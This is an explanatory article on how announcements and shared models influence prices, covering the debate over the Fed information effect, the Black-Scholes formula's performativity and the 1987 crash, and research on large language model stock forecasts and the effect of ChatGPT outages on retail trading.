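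In October the Fed kept its target between 3.75% and 4%, and Warsh did not explain what would justify another increase. Short-term yields fell. Ali Hassan of Thornburg Investment Management, quoted in Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains*, said that the refusal to give guidance "risks being self-defeating". In his interpretation, Warsh was counting on higher market rates to slow borrowing and bring inflation down, but his silence led investors to lower those rates. Yields might also have fallen because some investors had expected an increase that day. Using futures prices to measure how much the decision surprised investors would show how much of the fall came from leaving the rate alone.

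## Whether the Federal Reserve's announcements reveal its private forecasts

If the Fed understands the economy better than investors do, Warsh's shorter statements deprive them of useful information. Since the 1990s, economists have been testing whether the Fed has this advantage. Much of the evidence concerns private forecasters, who have often raised their growth forecasts in months when the Fed set rates higher than investors expected. Standard models, however, predict that an unexpected increase will slow the economy, because higher rates discourage borrowing.

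When the Fed raises interest rates, forecasters may infer that it sees a stronger economy than they do, and believe it. Economists call this the Fed information effect. According to the minutes of its June 2003 meeting, the FOMC decided against cutting its interest rate target by 0.50 percentage points partly because a cut that large might make people think policymakers were more worried about the economy than they actually were.

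### The Fed's staff forecasts against private ones

Before each FOMC meeting, the Fed's staff write a forecast called the Greenbook, which the Fed keeps secret for five years. Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, which they published in revised form in 2000, compared Greenbook inflation forecasts up to 1991 with three private ones. They estimated this equation:

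Actual inflation − private forecast = α + β × (Fed forecast − private forecast)

Suppose private forecasters expect inflation of 4% and the Fed expects 5%. If α is zero and β is 1, inflation will be 5% on average, so anyone who could see both forecasts should ignore the private one. If α and β are both zero, the Fed's forecast adds nothing. For horizons beyond the current quarter, most estimates of β were between 1 and 1.5. They changed little when the Romers used the Fed's forecast from a month earlier, so the Fed's advantage did not come from having more recent data. The Romers think the Fed's staff were better at interpreting data that everyone had.

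One study tested whether the Fed's actions reveal what it knows. When the Fed raised its target interest rate by one percentage point, its inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about 0.25 points above those of private forecasters, though this estimate was only marginally significant. After allowing for other news about inflation, the study found that private forecasters then raised their own forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

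In 2004 Faust, Swanson and Wright argued that the Fed's advantage on inflation came entirely from the early 1980s, when its chairman Paul Volcker brought inflation down faster than private forecasters expected. Romer and Romer, however, had left out October 1979 to December 1984 as a check, and β remained close to 1. In *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, D'Agostino and Whelan (2008) found that from 1992 to 2001 the Fed's forecasts were better than private ones only for inflation and only over a very short horizon.

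### Growth forecasts after a surprise

Nakamura and Steinsson measured the puzzle for economic growth in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2013, revised 2018). They used 120 scheduled FOMC announcements from 1995 to 2014 and the Blue Chip survey, which collects predictions from about 50 private forecasters at the start of each month. Their measure of the surprise combines the target and path surprises from the same 30-minute window into one number. When the surprise was one percentage point higher, the average growth forecast for the next three quarters rose by 1.01 points more that month, with a standard error of 0.32. Actual surprises are much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 points, which corresponds to a change of about 0.05 points in the growth forecast.

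Nakamura and Steinsson found that surprise interest rate increases were more common when the Fed's Greenbook growth forecast was above the Blue Chip forecast of private economists, and that the gap narrowed afterwards. They concede that the Fed has almost no secret data, but point out that stock analysts can move prices by interpreting public facts. Shares in the mortgage lender Countrywide fell 13% on 15 August 2007, the day Kenneth Bruce of Merrill Lynch downgraded it.

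They then fitted a model of the economy to these results. In the model, about two-thirds of the rise in inflation-adjusted interest rates after a surprise rate increase came from investors deciding that the economy could support higher rates, and only a third came from an actual tightening of policy. The model needs a large information effect to explain why growth forecasts rose, so the two-thirds estimate is only as reliable as the finding that they did.

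Even if the effect is this large, the Fed's announcement may barely change growth itself. Nakamura and Steinsson note that much of what the Fed reveals would have come out anyway, so the announcement only brings that news forward, as Schneider's report may have done for Micron.

### Sorting surprises by the reaction of share prices

In 2020, Jarociński and Karadi proposed using share prices to separate the information about the economy in central bank announcements from changes in policy. If investors learn only that policy will be tighter, shares should fall as interest rates rise. If they learn that the economy is stronger than they thought, shares may rise too. The researchers applied this rule to announcements in the United States and the euro area. They estimated that output falls after a surprise rate increase that reflects only tighter policy but rises after one that carries good news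 about the economy.

The rule can misclassify an announcement. On 20 March 2001 the Fed cut its target by 0.50 percentage points when many investors had hoped for 0.75. Shares fell 0.68% in half an hour. Investors bet that the Fed would have to cut more later, so futures rates for May to August fell by between 0.06 and 0.10 percentage points. Measured by expected rates over the year, this was a surprise cut accompanied by falling shares. Under the rule, it would count as the Fed revealing bad news about the economy, but investors may just have been disappointed by the size of the cut.

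### The same news, read twice

Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, argue that the Fed and private forecasters respond to the same public news, and that the Fed responds more strongly than investors expect. In their account, forecasters do not learn about the economy from the Fed.

They express this in a simple model. The Fed sets its rate at a × x, where x is how far output is above its normal level, plus a random deviation. Everyone can see x, but investors have to guess a, and their guess is â. The surprise is therefore

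Surprise = (a − â) × x + random deviation

Suppose the Fed adds 0.6 points to its rate for each 1% that output is above normal, but investors think it adds 0.5. If output is 2% above normal, investors expect the Fed to add 1.0 points and it adds 1.2, so the surprise is 0.2 points. If output is 2% below normal, the surprise is −0.2 points. Surprise increases therefore tend to come when the economy is strong, even though the Fed knows nothing about the economy that investors don't. The only private information the announcement reveals is about how the Fed makes decisions.

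The timing of the Blue Chip survey produces the puzzle. Forecasters answer in the first few business days of the month, and the FOMC announces its decision, on average, on the seventeenth. In between, the government usually publishes the employment report and figures for inflation and retail sales, so the next survey reflects this news as well as the Fed's decision. Nakamura and Steinsson acknowledge that their growth result requires a stronger assumption than their interest rate results, because the surprise in the Fed's announcement must be unrelated to anything else that changed forecasts during the month.

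Suppose a strong employment report leads forecasters to raise their growth forecasts by 0.075 points. It also leads the Fed to set rates 0.05 points higher than investors expected, and this surprise lowers the growth forecasts by 0.03 points. The next survey shows a net rise of 0.045 points. A researcher who compares that rise with the surprise will find that growth forecasts rise by 0.9 points for each point of surprise, although the surprise itself lowers them by 0.6 points.

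Bauer and Swanson first reproduced the growth result, estimating 0.92, compared with Nakamura and Steinsson's 1.01. The eight announcements that most influenced the result fit Bauer and Swanson's account. Four came when the economy was clearly weakening (March 2001, September 2007, January 2008 and April 2008), and four came when it was strengthening (May 1999, November 1999, June 2003 and January 2004).

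### The regressions before and after adding the news

The next step was to collect the public news available before each announcement from 1990 to 2019, including surprises in the employment, growth and inflation figures, an index summarising the month's economic data, and changes in share prices, commodity prices and bond yields over the previous thirteen weeks. This news explained 64% of the variation in revisions to unemployment forecasts, 40% for growth and 31% for inflation.

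Economic and financial news from before the Fed's announcements predicted the surprises in them, explaining between 12% and 20% of their variation. A 10% rise in share prices over the thirteen weeks before an announcement predicted a surprise increase in interest rates of about 0.015 percentage points. This is odd, because traders had already seen the news and should have allowed for it. Bauer and Swanson think that traders repeatedly underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond to news, perhaps because it was becoming more responsive over time.

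Miranda-Agrippino suggested in 2017 that futures rates also include a reward for bearing risk, which changes with the economy. But professional forecasts of the federal funds rate contain no such reward, and Bauer and Swanson found that the same kinds of news also predicted the errors in those forecasts.

Finally, they estimated the effect of a one-point surprise on Blue Chip forecasts with and without the earlier news. Standard errors are in brackets:

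| Private forecast | Direction standard models predict | Without the news | With the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Up | −0.39 (0.19) | +0.33 (0.14) |
| Economic growth | Down | +0.33 (0.30) | −0.59 (0.26) |
| Inflation | Down | +0.29 (0.17) | −0.04 (0.16) |
| Variation explained | | 1–2% | 31–65% |

When the estimates leave out the news, forecasts of unemployment, growth and inflation all move in the opposite direction from what standard models predict. When they include it, the unemployment and growth forecasts move as expected, and the effect on inflation forecasts is close to zero. The unexpected growth result is already weak in the first column, because the sample period here is longer than Nakamura and Steinsson's and includes unscheduled meetings and the worst of the financial crisis.

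This is strong evidence that earlier news produced the puzzle, but it does not show that the information effect is zero. The −0.59 combines all of an announcement's effects on growth forecasts. If tighter policy alone lowered them by 0.9 points and information raised them by 0.3, the result would be about the same. Bauer and Swanson accept that this could hide a small information effect. The choice of news also matters, since a researcher who tries enough variables will find some that predict past surprises by chance. Nakamura and Steinsson raised this concern about the predictability of surprises in general.

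### Asking the forecasters

In July 2019 Bauer and Swanson asked the chief economists of all 52 firms in the Blue Chip panel how they revise their forecasts after a Fed announcement, and 36 replied. If the federal funds rate were unexpectedly high, 18 would lower their growth forecasts, 13 would leave them unchanged, none would raise them, and five said it would depend on other factors. Of the 34 who said how they responded to the FOMC's published projections of growth, unemployment and inflation, 24 did not revise their forecasts, and one respondent wrote that they trusted their own outlook more than the Fed's.

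Forecasters sell their judgement, so they may be reluctant to admit to following someone else's, even in a confidential survey. They also answered the survey in 2019, long after the years in which the evidence for an information effect is strongest. Records of what forecasters did are more reliable. One leading firm, Macroeconomic Advisers, updates its estimates of growth in the current and next quarter as data arrive, and since 2002 it had never changed them in response to an FOMC announcement. However, a change in interest rates mostly affects growth further ahead, so these short-term estimates may not reflect some of what the firm learned from the announcements.

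### Market reactions and forecast accuracy

If the announcements that drive Nakamura and Steinsson's result revealed a stronger economy, shares should have fallen less after surprise rate increases in those announcements than in others. Bauer and Swanson compared the ten most influential announcements with the other 110. A surprise increase of 0.05 percentage points lowered the S&P 500 by about 0.40% among the ten and 0.36% among the rest. The dollar also reacted similarly in both groups.

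Ten announcements are too few for this evidence to be decisive. The estimated falls for a one-point surprise are 8.0% and 7.1%, each with a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The true fall on the ten dates could therefore be about four percentage points smaller than on the others, which would be a sizable information effect.

From 1990 to 2013, the Fed's Greenbook forecasts and the private sector's Blue Chip forecasts for the current and next three quarters had almost the same typical errors: 0.42 points each for unemployment, 1.64 against 1.60 for growth, and 1.13 against 1.05 for inflation. The Fed was clearly better only at estimating inflation in the current quarter.

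Nakamura and Steinsson point out that the Fed could have private information even if its forecasts are no more accurate than private ones, because each side might know something the other does not. Bauer and Swanson reply that the Fed follows private forecasts closely, so if it knew anything more, its own forecasts should be better. But the Fed might not use private forecasts as well as it could. When Bauer and Swanson combined private forecasts of next quarter's unemployment with the Fed's Greenbook forecasts, the best mixture put a weight of 0.60 on the Greenbook, with a standard error of 0.25. That suggests private forecasters could have learned something from the Greenbook, though it was the more recent forecast about half the time.

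### Whether the effect has faded

Several researchers think that the information effect was real and has weakened. In a 2020 VoxEU column, Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan reported that the Fed's advantage in forecasting next quarter's growth had disappeared since 2005. In data from 1979 to 2003, industrial production rose after a surprise tightening, contrary to the usual expectation. It no longer rose when they used a measure of surprises that removes what the Fed's own forecasts can predict. From 2004 to 2014, production fell with either measure.

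The date is approximate because their test uses 15-year windows, and one centred on 2005 runs from about 1997 to 2012. They also later softened the claim. The column had said that the channel was gone, but Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2023), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, report "substantially weaker" evidence for it in recent years.

They attribute the change to the Fed's greater openness. The Fed announced its decisions, published its minutes sooner from December 2004, and gave more guidance about future rates. Private forecasters could then learn the Fed's view before the next announcement. If so, their forecasts may be as accurate as the Fed's partly because they have already learned from it. Cieslak and Schrimpf found in 2019 that information about the economy played a small part in FOMC announcements but a larger one in the minutes and the chair's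 speeches. Bauer and Swanson limit their conclusions to FOMC announcements.

Researchers still disagree about the early 2000s. Lunsford found in 2020 that the information effect was present from February 2000 to August 2003 but not afterwards. Bauer and Swanson agree about the later years, but they say that in the earlier period the Fed was responding to changes everyone could see, a weakening economy in early 2001 and an improving one in mid-2003. Their data begin in 1990, so they offer little evidence about the 1970s and 1980s, which supplied most of the Romers' evidence.

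More recent work has not settled the question. Ai and Hu (2025) support the information effect with a model whose predictions match how asset prices respond to the Fed information shocks they measure, but this support depends on measuring the shocks correctly, which is the point in dispute. *It's not always about the money, sometimes it's about sending a message* (2021) deals with the problem of earlier news more directly. It compares the Fed's statements with newspaper articles from around each meeting, which represent what the public knew, and finds that the statements do reveal information about the economy. However, newspapers don't record everything professional forecasters know.

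*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) credits Bauer and Swanson with showing that much of the apparent information effect disappears once researchers allow for earlier movements in asset prices, but adds that "the debate is not closed". *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) suggests that press coverage may also shape how people interpret a decision. *Monetary Policy Forecast Errors and Inflation Compensation under Sovereign Stress in Brazil* (2026) still treats central-bank information as a competing explanation for its results. It measures surprises against forecasts from the Friday of the week before each decision, which leaves several days for other news to arrive.

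### What would decide the matter

The best test would compare private growth forecasts made just before and just after an announcement, so that the month's other news could not affect the difference. Many forecasting firms already revise their numbers between surveys, so the data may exist, but researchers would need data from many firms over many years.

A second test would put both explanations into one regression. If the information effect is real, surprises should depend on the gap between the Fed's forecast and private ones even after allowing for public news. Nakamura and Steinsson's Greenbook result does not show this if the Blue Chip forecast was older than the Greenbook one, because the gap could then reflect an employment report released in between. That gap would also narrow once private forecasters took the report into account. Miranda-Agrippino and Ricco removed the part of each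 surprise that the Fed's secret forecasts predict. Bauer and Swanson note, in support of their own explanation, that using the public Blue Chip forecasts instead gives very similar results.

For FOMC announcements since about 2004, the evidence favours Bauer and Swanson. The evidence for earlier decades is less clear, because private forecasters had fewer ways to learn what the Fed thought.

Bauer and Swanson's explanation also shows why measuring the Fed's surprise in a narrow window around the announcement is not always enough to isolate the announcement's effect. Nakamura and Steinsson measured the surprise over 30 minutes but the forecasters' response over a month. Bauer and Swanson's model implies that earlier estimates of how bond yields and share prices respond within half an hour are still reliable, because the response is measured over the same short window as the surprise. For slower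 outcomes, such as growth forecasts or output, researchers should first remove the part of the surprise that public news predicts.

A similar problem arises when analysts upgrade a share just after good company news, but an accurate time stamp can show that the price moved before the upgrade. Time stamps would not help with the Fed, because it announced its decision before forecasters answered the next survey. If a forecaster publishes after a piece of news but before other people respond to it, the forecaster will seem to influence them even if they ignore the forecast.

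## How an option pricing formula changed option prices

Analysts, rating agencies and central banks move prices through announcements, but traders can also move prices by adopting a formula. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option, and Robert C. Merton published a more rigorous argument for it. The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options exchange, opened the same year. The formula fitted prices there poorly at first and closely a few years later. The sociologist MacKenzie (2006) argues in *An Engine, Not a Camera* that the fit improved partly because traders used the formula.

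### Copying an option

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, called the strike price, on or before a given date. A put option gives the right to sell at a set price.

Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $110 or $90 in a month. A call with a strike price of $100 will then pay either $10 or nothing. Ignoring interest, a trader can get the same result by borrowing $45 and buying half a share for $50. If the share rises, her half is worth $55, and she has $10 left after repaying the loan. If it falls, her half is worth $45, which just repays the loan. This copy of the option costs her $5 of her own money, so the option should cost $5 too. If somebody offers $6 for the option, she can sell it, set up the copy and keep $1 whatever happens. Traders call this arbitrage, which means profiting from a price difference at little or no risk.

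The chance that the share will rise does not affect the option's value. An optimist and a pessimist who can both buy the share for $100 should agree that the option is worth $5. MacKenzie (2003) recounts in *An Equation and its Worlds* that Black and Scholes were surprised when the share's expected return dropped out of their equation.

A real share can reach many prices, so the trader has to keep adjusting her copy, buying more of the share as it rises and selling as it falls. Merton showed that the copy would match the option exactly if she could adjust it continuously and at no cost. Even a tiny trading cost makes continuous adjustment impossible, so Black preferred an older argument, that investors could spread any leftover risk across many holdings.

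### The formula and its inputs

The formula for a call option on a share that pays no dividend is:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years and r the interest rate on a safe loan. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the share's returns over a year. N(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The first term is the value of the shares in the copy, and the second is the amount borrowed.

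For a three-month call with a strike price of $100 on a $100 share, an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 30% give a d₁ of 0.142 and a d₂ of −0.008, so N(d₁) is 0.556 and N(d₂) is 0.497. The trader buys 0.556 of a share for $55.63 and borrows $49.17, and the option is worth the difference, $6.46. At a volatility of 20% it would be worth $4.49.

Traders can look up every input except volatility, which they have to estimate. They can also run the formula backwards to find the implied volatility, which is the volatility that would produce the market price. If the option in the example sells for $7.64, its implied volatility is 36%.

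### Chicago from 1973

Black and Scholes first tested the formula on a broker's records from the small, informal options market in New York. The formula fit the prices only approximately, and sellers generally got favourable prices. Dan Galai, a doctoral student, then tested it on the Chicago exchange's first six months of trading, according to FH Magazine's *Cboe Global Markets*. MacKenzie reports that the fit was worse than in New York.

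Black began selling printed sheets of theoretical prices to traders. Market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell options all day, used the sheets to find options that were expensive or cheap compared with others on the same share. Suppose two calls on a share expire on the same day but have different strike prices, and their market prices imply volatilities of 36% and 30%. A market maker would sell the first and buy the second to offset the risk. Enough trades like this would lower the first price and raise the second until the two implied volatilities matched.

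Economists mainly test the formula by checking whether all options on a share that expire on the same day imply the same volatility, since a share has only one. Traders who used the formula to choose their trades helped it pass by bringing these figures closer together. They could do this even if the volatility on the sheet was wrong, because two options that both imply 40% pass just as well as two that both imply 30%.

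According to MacKenzie, the remaining differences between market prices and the formula's prices were too small to matter economically by the second half of the 1970s. Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, a blog post that draws on MacKenzie's work with Yuval Millo, reports that the prices of share index options typically deviated from the formula's by under 1% by 1986.

Such figures depend on how researchers choose the prices. Mark Rubinstein, who carried out the most thorough early tests, found that Polaroid's shares could stay at $37.50 while one of its call options traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50, a range of about 7%. He therefore used weighted averages, so a close fit doesn't mean that the formula matched every trade. He also left out trades in the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day.

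In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) also attribute the improvement to the market becoming more like the one Black and Scholes had assumed. Their formula assumes that trading is free, that anyone can borrow any amount at the safe interest rate, and that short sellers face no penalty. None of this was close to true in 1973. Commissions were high, and a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation T stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit. The formula helped make its borrowing assumption true when regulators later let options market makers borrow the full cost of the shares they held as a hedge, provided the number of shares was close to the one the formula gave.

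### Four grades of influence

MacKenzie distinguishes four ways in which an economic model can affect a market, each of the last two being a special case of the one in the second row:

| MacKenzie's term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People in the market use the model | Traders consult a price sheet |
| Effective performativity | Using it changes what happens in the market | Officials stop treating options as gambling |
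| Barnesian performativity | Using it makes the market more like the model | Arbitrage brings implied volatilities together |
| Counterperformativity | Using it makes the market less like the model | Hedging causes price jumps that the model rules out |

The lowest grade proves little because, as Healy (2006) points out in *MacKenzie's Engine*, people produce a market by what they do, so they "perform" it almost by definition. They may also use a model without it making any difference, as Mirowski and Nik-Khah suggest happened when the US government sold radio frequencies in auctions that economists had supposedly designed with game theory.

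American states had banned options in the nineteenth century, and Congress nearly did so after the crash of 1929. Burton Rissman, the Chicago exchange's lawyer, recalled that once the formula became known, "I never heard the word 'gambling' again in relation to options." The change in reputation benefited the exchange, but it would not by itself bring any option's price closer to the formula's value.

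The third and fourth grades resemble self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. MacKenzie avoids those terms because they suggest that the effect depends on what people believe. A trader who doubts the formula, or has never heard of it, still acts on it if his firm has built it into its software or risk limits.

He also rejects the idea that any formula would have become true if enough important people had backed it. Suppose Black and Scholes had made a mistake that doubled every price. Traders who trusted them would have paid $12.92 for the option in the example, and anybody who sold it to them and bought the copy for $6.46 would have kept the difference. The cost of copying an option does not depend on what traders think the option is worth, whereas a forecast with a pass-through of 1 is right whatever the analyst publishes.

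But arbitrage only keeps the price within a range. If commissions add $1 to the cost of the copy, nobody can profit from arbitrage at any price between $5.46 and $7.46. Traders who share a formula can settle on its price even if another price in the range would work equally well. The range would have been wide in 1973, when commissions were high, and would have narrowed as they fell.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

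In the 1980s some large investors used the same copying method to limit losses on whole portfolios of shares, a strategy called portfolio insurance. An investor who holds a $100 share and a put option with a strike price of $100 cannot end up with less than $100. Instead of buying the put, the investor can hold a mix of shares and safe bonds and adjust it as the share price moves.

With the inputs above, the formula gives a holding of 0.56 of a share for each share insured. If the price drops at once, the holding falls to 0.29 at $90 and 0.09 at $80. An investor who insures 100 shares must therefore sell about 47 of them during a sudden 20% fall. One small investor can do that without affecting the market, but if many large investors do it together, their sales push the price down further, which obliges them to sell more.

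The formula assumes that share prices move in many small steps and that hedging doesn't affect them. Mass selling by portfolio insurers can break both assumptions. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title word for cases like this, where using a model creates events at odds with it, and not for cases where the model simply fails.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, and S&P 500 futures fell 29%. Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated that if price changes followed the pattern Black and Scholes assumed, the probability of such a fall in the futures would have been about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. The assumed pattern therefore cannot be right, whatever caused the crash.

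How much portfolio insurance contributed to the fall in share prices is still disputed. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded in 1988 that mechanical selling by portfolio insurers, along with sales by a few mutual funds, played a large part. The same year, the economist Richard Roll pointed out that share prices fell in all 23 countries he examined, and that most of them had larger falls than the United States, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice. Some foreign markets may have been following New York, but Roll's comparison makes it hard to blame the insurers for the whole fall. MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, says only that portfolio insurance possibly made the crash worse.

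The S&P 500 itself fell about 20% that day, nine percentage points less than the futures. One would expect such a gap from heavy selling by portfolio insurers, because they sold mostly futures, which are cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. But the index also understated the fall, because it included shares that had not traded for some time and whose last recorded prices were too high. The evidence supports the view that portfolio insurance made the fall faster and deeper, but it is not enough to calculate precisely how much.

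Option prices have differed from the formula ever since. Put options on the index with strike prices far below the current level, which pay out only if the market crashes, now cost more than the formula predicts. Their implied volatility is higher than that of options with strike prices near the current level, a pattern called the volatility skew. Traders may have learned that crashes are more common than Black and Scholes assumed, but a later study by Jackwerth found the skew too large for that to be the whole explanation. MacKenzie suggests that sellers also want compensation for the danger that another crash will bankrupt them, as the 1987 crash nearly did to many market makers.

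*Price Deviations of S&P 500 Index Options from the Black-Scholes Formula* finds that the gaps between market prices and the formula's prices follow a stable pattern, which helps to predict future implied volatilities. Traders have adapted the formula in many ways but still use its method of calculating the cost of copying an option.

If portfolio insurance caused much of the crash, using the formula helped make it less accurate, and the skew is an example of counterperformativity. If it played only a small part, traders merely learned from the crash that one of the formula's assumptions had always been false.

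### Other explanations for the close fit

Option prices might have moved towards the formula even if traders had never used it. The mathematician Edward Thorp and the economist Sheen Kassouf described a similar way of hedging options in 1967 and earned returns far above the risk-free interest rate with it. So a few traders already knew how to exploit mispriced options, and cheaper trading would have helped others do the same. MacKenzie accepts that new technology reduced trading costs. But costs kept falling after 1987 while the formula's fit to prices got worse, so falling costs cannot be the whole explanation.

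*Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) gives the most detailed evidence that the formula mattered less than MacKenzie thinks. Mixon collected the prices that New York brokers quoted for options on about a dozen shares between 1873 and 1875, a century before the formula, and compared them with modern prices. In both periods, implied volatility was usually higher than the share's actual volatility, the implied volatilities of different shares rose and fell together, and there was a volatility skew.

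The main change was a fall in the general level of prices. For a share with an actual volatility of 30%, Mixon estimates that a one-month option's implied volatility fell from 54% in the 1870s to 36% on a modern exchange. On a $100 share, ignoring interest, this lowers the option's price from about $6.21 to $4.14, compared with $3.45 if implied volatility matched the actual 30%. He found that the gap between implied and actual volatility narrowed as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, when few traders could have been using the formula. He concludes that the exchange directly caused the growth in options trading and that the formula played a supporting role.

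This is a strong objection to the claim that the formula made options cheaper, but a weaker one to the claim that it brought the implied volatilities of different options on the same share together. If traders priced in a skew both in the 1870s and after 1987, the close fit in between looks unusual, and it came when traders relied on the formula most directly. Even then the fit was not perfect. Rubinstein found in 1985 that the skew still existed but had changed direction over time.

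Brisset argues that the crash of 1987 shows the model never became self-fulfilling. His objection is convincing if a self-fulfilling model has to keep the market in line with it permanently. But MacKenzie claims only that traders' use of the formula improved its fit for a time, which is compatible with prices later departing from it. Traders becoming better informed could explain both changes, since they may have learned the formula in the 1970s and its limits in 1987. In that account, the formula still changed prices, but by teaching traders something useful.

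A further objection is that the formula is not a forecast, because it gives the option price consistent with today's share price and does not predict whether the share will rise. But calculating that price requires an estimate of how much the share will move, so each of Black's sheets contained a forecast of volatility. One could judge a sheet against the option's market price, which its readers influenced through their trades, or against how much the share went on to move, which they influenced much less, except when they hedged on the scale of 1987.

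### An influence without a date

Traders adopted the option formula over several years, so researchers cannot time its effect on prices to the second, as Busse and Green could with an analyst's opinion. With no event window in which to look for an abnormal return, researchers have to compare prices before and after the formula's adoption, but commissions, regulations and the exchange itself also changed over that period. MacKenzie concedes that such evidence is consistent with his argument but does not prove it.

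A better test would compare options that Black's sheets covered with similar options they left out. If the formula changed prices, those of the covered options should have moved toward its values first. Once traders learned the method, they would have priced the other options somewhat closer to the formula too, so the comparison would probably understate the effect.

The test for reversal also works differently here. After *Mad Money*, prices drifted back because the burst of buying ended. Traders who use a formula reapply it every day, so its influence can last for years without any new information. The same could happen if many traders relied on one AI model. The formula's influence weakens when traders change it, as they did after October 1987.

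## How AI forecasts and advice already affect trading

Many investors now ask one of a few large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) about shares. In a survey of 2,175 retail investors, individuals who trade for themselves, nearly half already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024, *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*). *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) cites other surveys that put the figure above 40%.

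These surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so the share is probably higher now. But it includes people who ask a chatbot to explain a company's accounts as well as those who ask which shares to buy. CUHK Business School describes research in which users responded better to short, opinionated answers than to long or complex ones, which gives chatbot providers a reason to offer a firm view.

Professionals, including brokers' analysts, use the models too. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds using generative AI earned abnormal returns 2% to 4% a year higher than hedge funds that did not adopt it, while other kinds of funds gained nothing. It attributes part of the advantage to the hedge funds' AI specialists, so buying access to a model may not be enough.

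### How good the forecasts are

Lopez-Lira and Tang used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score news headlines as good or bad for a company. According to Ntale (2026), in *AI Trading*, the scores predicted the next day's share return better than older methods based on lists of positive and negative words. This suggests that investors took more than a day to absorb some headlines. If more people trade on such scores, prices should reflect headlines sooner and the scores should become less useful. In the meantime, early users may profit partly because later users of the same model buy after them.

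Tests on past prices can overstate how well a model forecasts, because its training text may describe what happened next. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) avoided this problem by collecting forecasts in real time for *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score every company in Spain's IBEX-35 index on how likely it was to beat the index. For each assistant, they calculated the return from buying the five highest-scoring shares and selling short the five lowest.

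| How they asked | Average monthly return above the index | Correct calls on whether a share would beat the index |
|---|---|---|
| A simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Instructions listing the measures and weights to use | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| The same instructions, with a person correcting errors | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The 0.35% return is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other two returns are large, but the test lasted only ten months. With so few observations, an average must be about 2.26 standard errors from zero, rather than 1.96, to be significant at the usual 5% level. By that standard, the human-corrected results for Gemini and Perplexity are significant, while those for ChatGPT and DeepSeek are not. The corrections also sometimes continued after the month had begun. The researchers used only earlier data, but by then they could have seen how the shares were doing.

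Many of the errors they corrected were basic. One answer assessed the travel-technology firm Amadeus IT Group using the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire. Others treated a low share price relative to earnings as a bad sign, though it can mean the share is cheap. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk concluded that the models improved during the study but were still not reliable enough to use unsupervised.

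Some of the forecasts' success could be price impact, if other investors were asking the same assistants similar questions and buying the same shares. There is little sign of this in the results. Ordinary investors are most likely to ask the simple question, and the answers to it earned almost nothing, so any price rise those answers caused was too small to matter or faded within the month. But the IBEX-35 contains Spain's largest listed companies, and Jim Cramer's recommendations moved large companies' shares far less than small ones, so AI advice might affect smaller companies more.

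### What happened when ChatGPT stopped working

Investors may consult a chatbot more on days with important news, when they would trade more anyway. To separate the chatbot's effect on trading from the effect of the news, researchers have studied outages, which cut off access at times investors do not choose.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) compares trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news and for those with more institutional shareholders that trade frequently. Share prices also varied less, and each trade moved the price less, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that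 fewer well-informed people were trading. They also found that the use of AI made prices more informative in the long run.

The study covers 21 outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 shares, it compares every five-minute interval in an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days, which removes differences between companies and between times of day.

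| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Volume of trading by retail investors | −5.6% |
| Number of trades by retail investors | −6.3% |
| How far a trade moves the price | −15% |
| Volatility | −9.0% |
| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

If 40% of retail investors used ChatGPT and traded as much as the rest, a 5.6% fall in volume would mean that about one in seven of those users' trades depended on access to it at that moment. The true share could be higher, because some users may have switched to another chatbot.

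Heavy use can overload a service, so outages could coincide with unusual days. He got similar results after excluding days with company news, inflation data or Federal Reserve decisions, and a placebo test showed no effect.

She also found that shares moved together less during ChatGPT outages. The strongest common pattern explained 17.0% of the variation in their five-minute returns at normal times and 11.4% during outages. She concludes that ChatGPT leads retail investors to similar views, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out.

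Cheng et al. and He agree that ChatGPT increased trading and volatility, but disagree on whether it informed investors or made them overreact. Price reversals help to separate the two explanations. When ChatGPT was available, prices fell for several minutes after heavy retail selling and recovered over the next three to five days, as they would after an overreaction. But most estimates of how this pattern changed during ChatGPT outages are only marginally significant.

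When ChatGPT was available, prices reversed after heavy retail selling but not after heavy retail buying. Three days after heavy buying during an outage, returns were significantly lower than after similar buying at other times. That fits the view that ChatGPT helped buyers choose better, so He's own estimates support her explanation for selling but not for buying.

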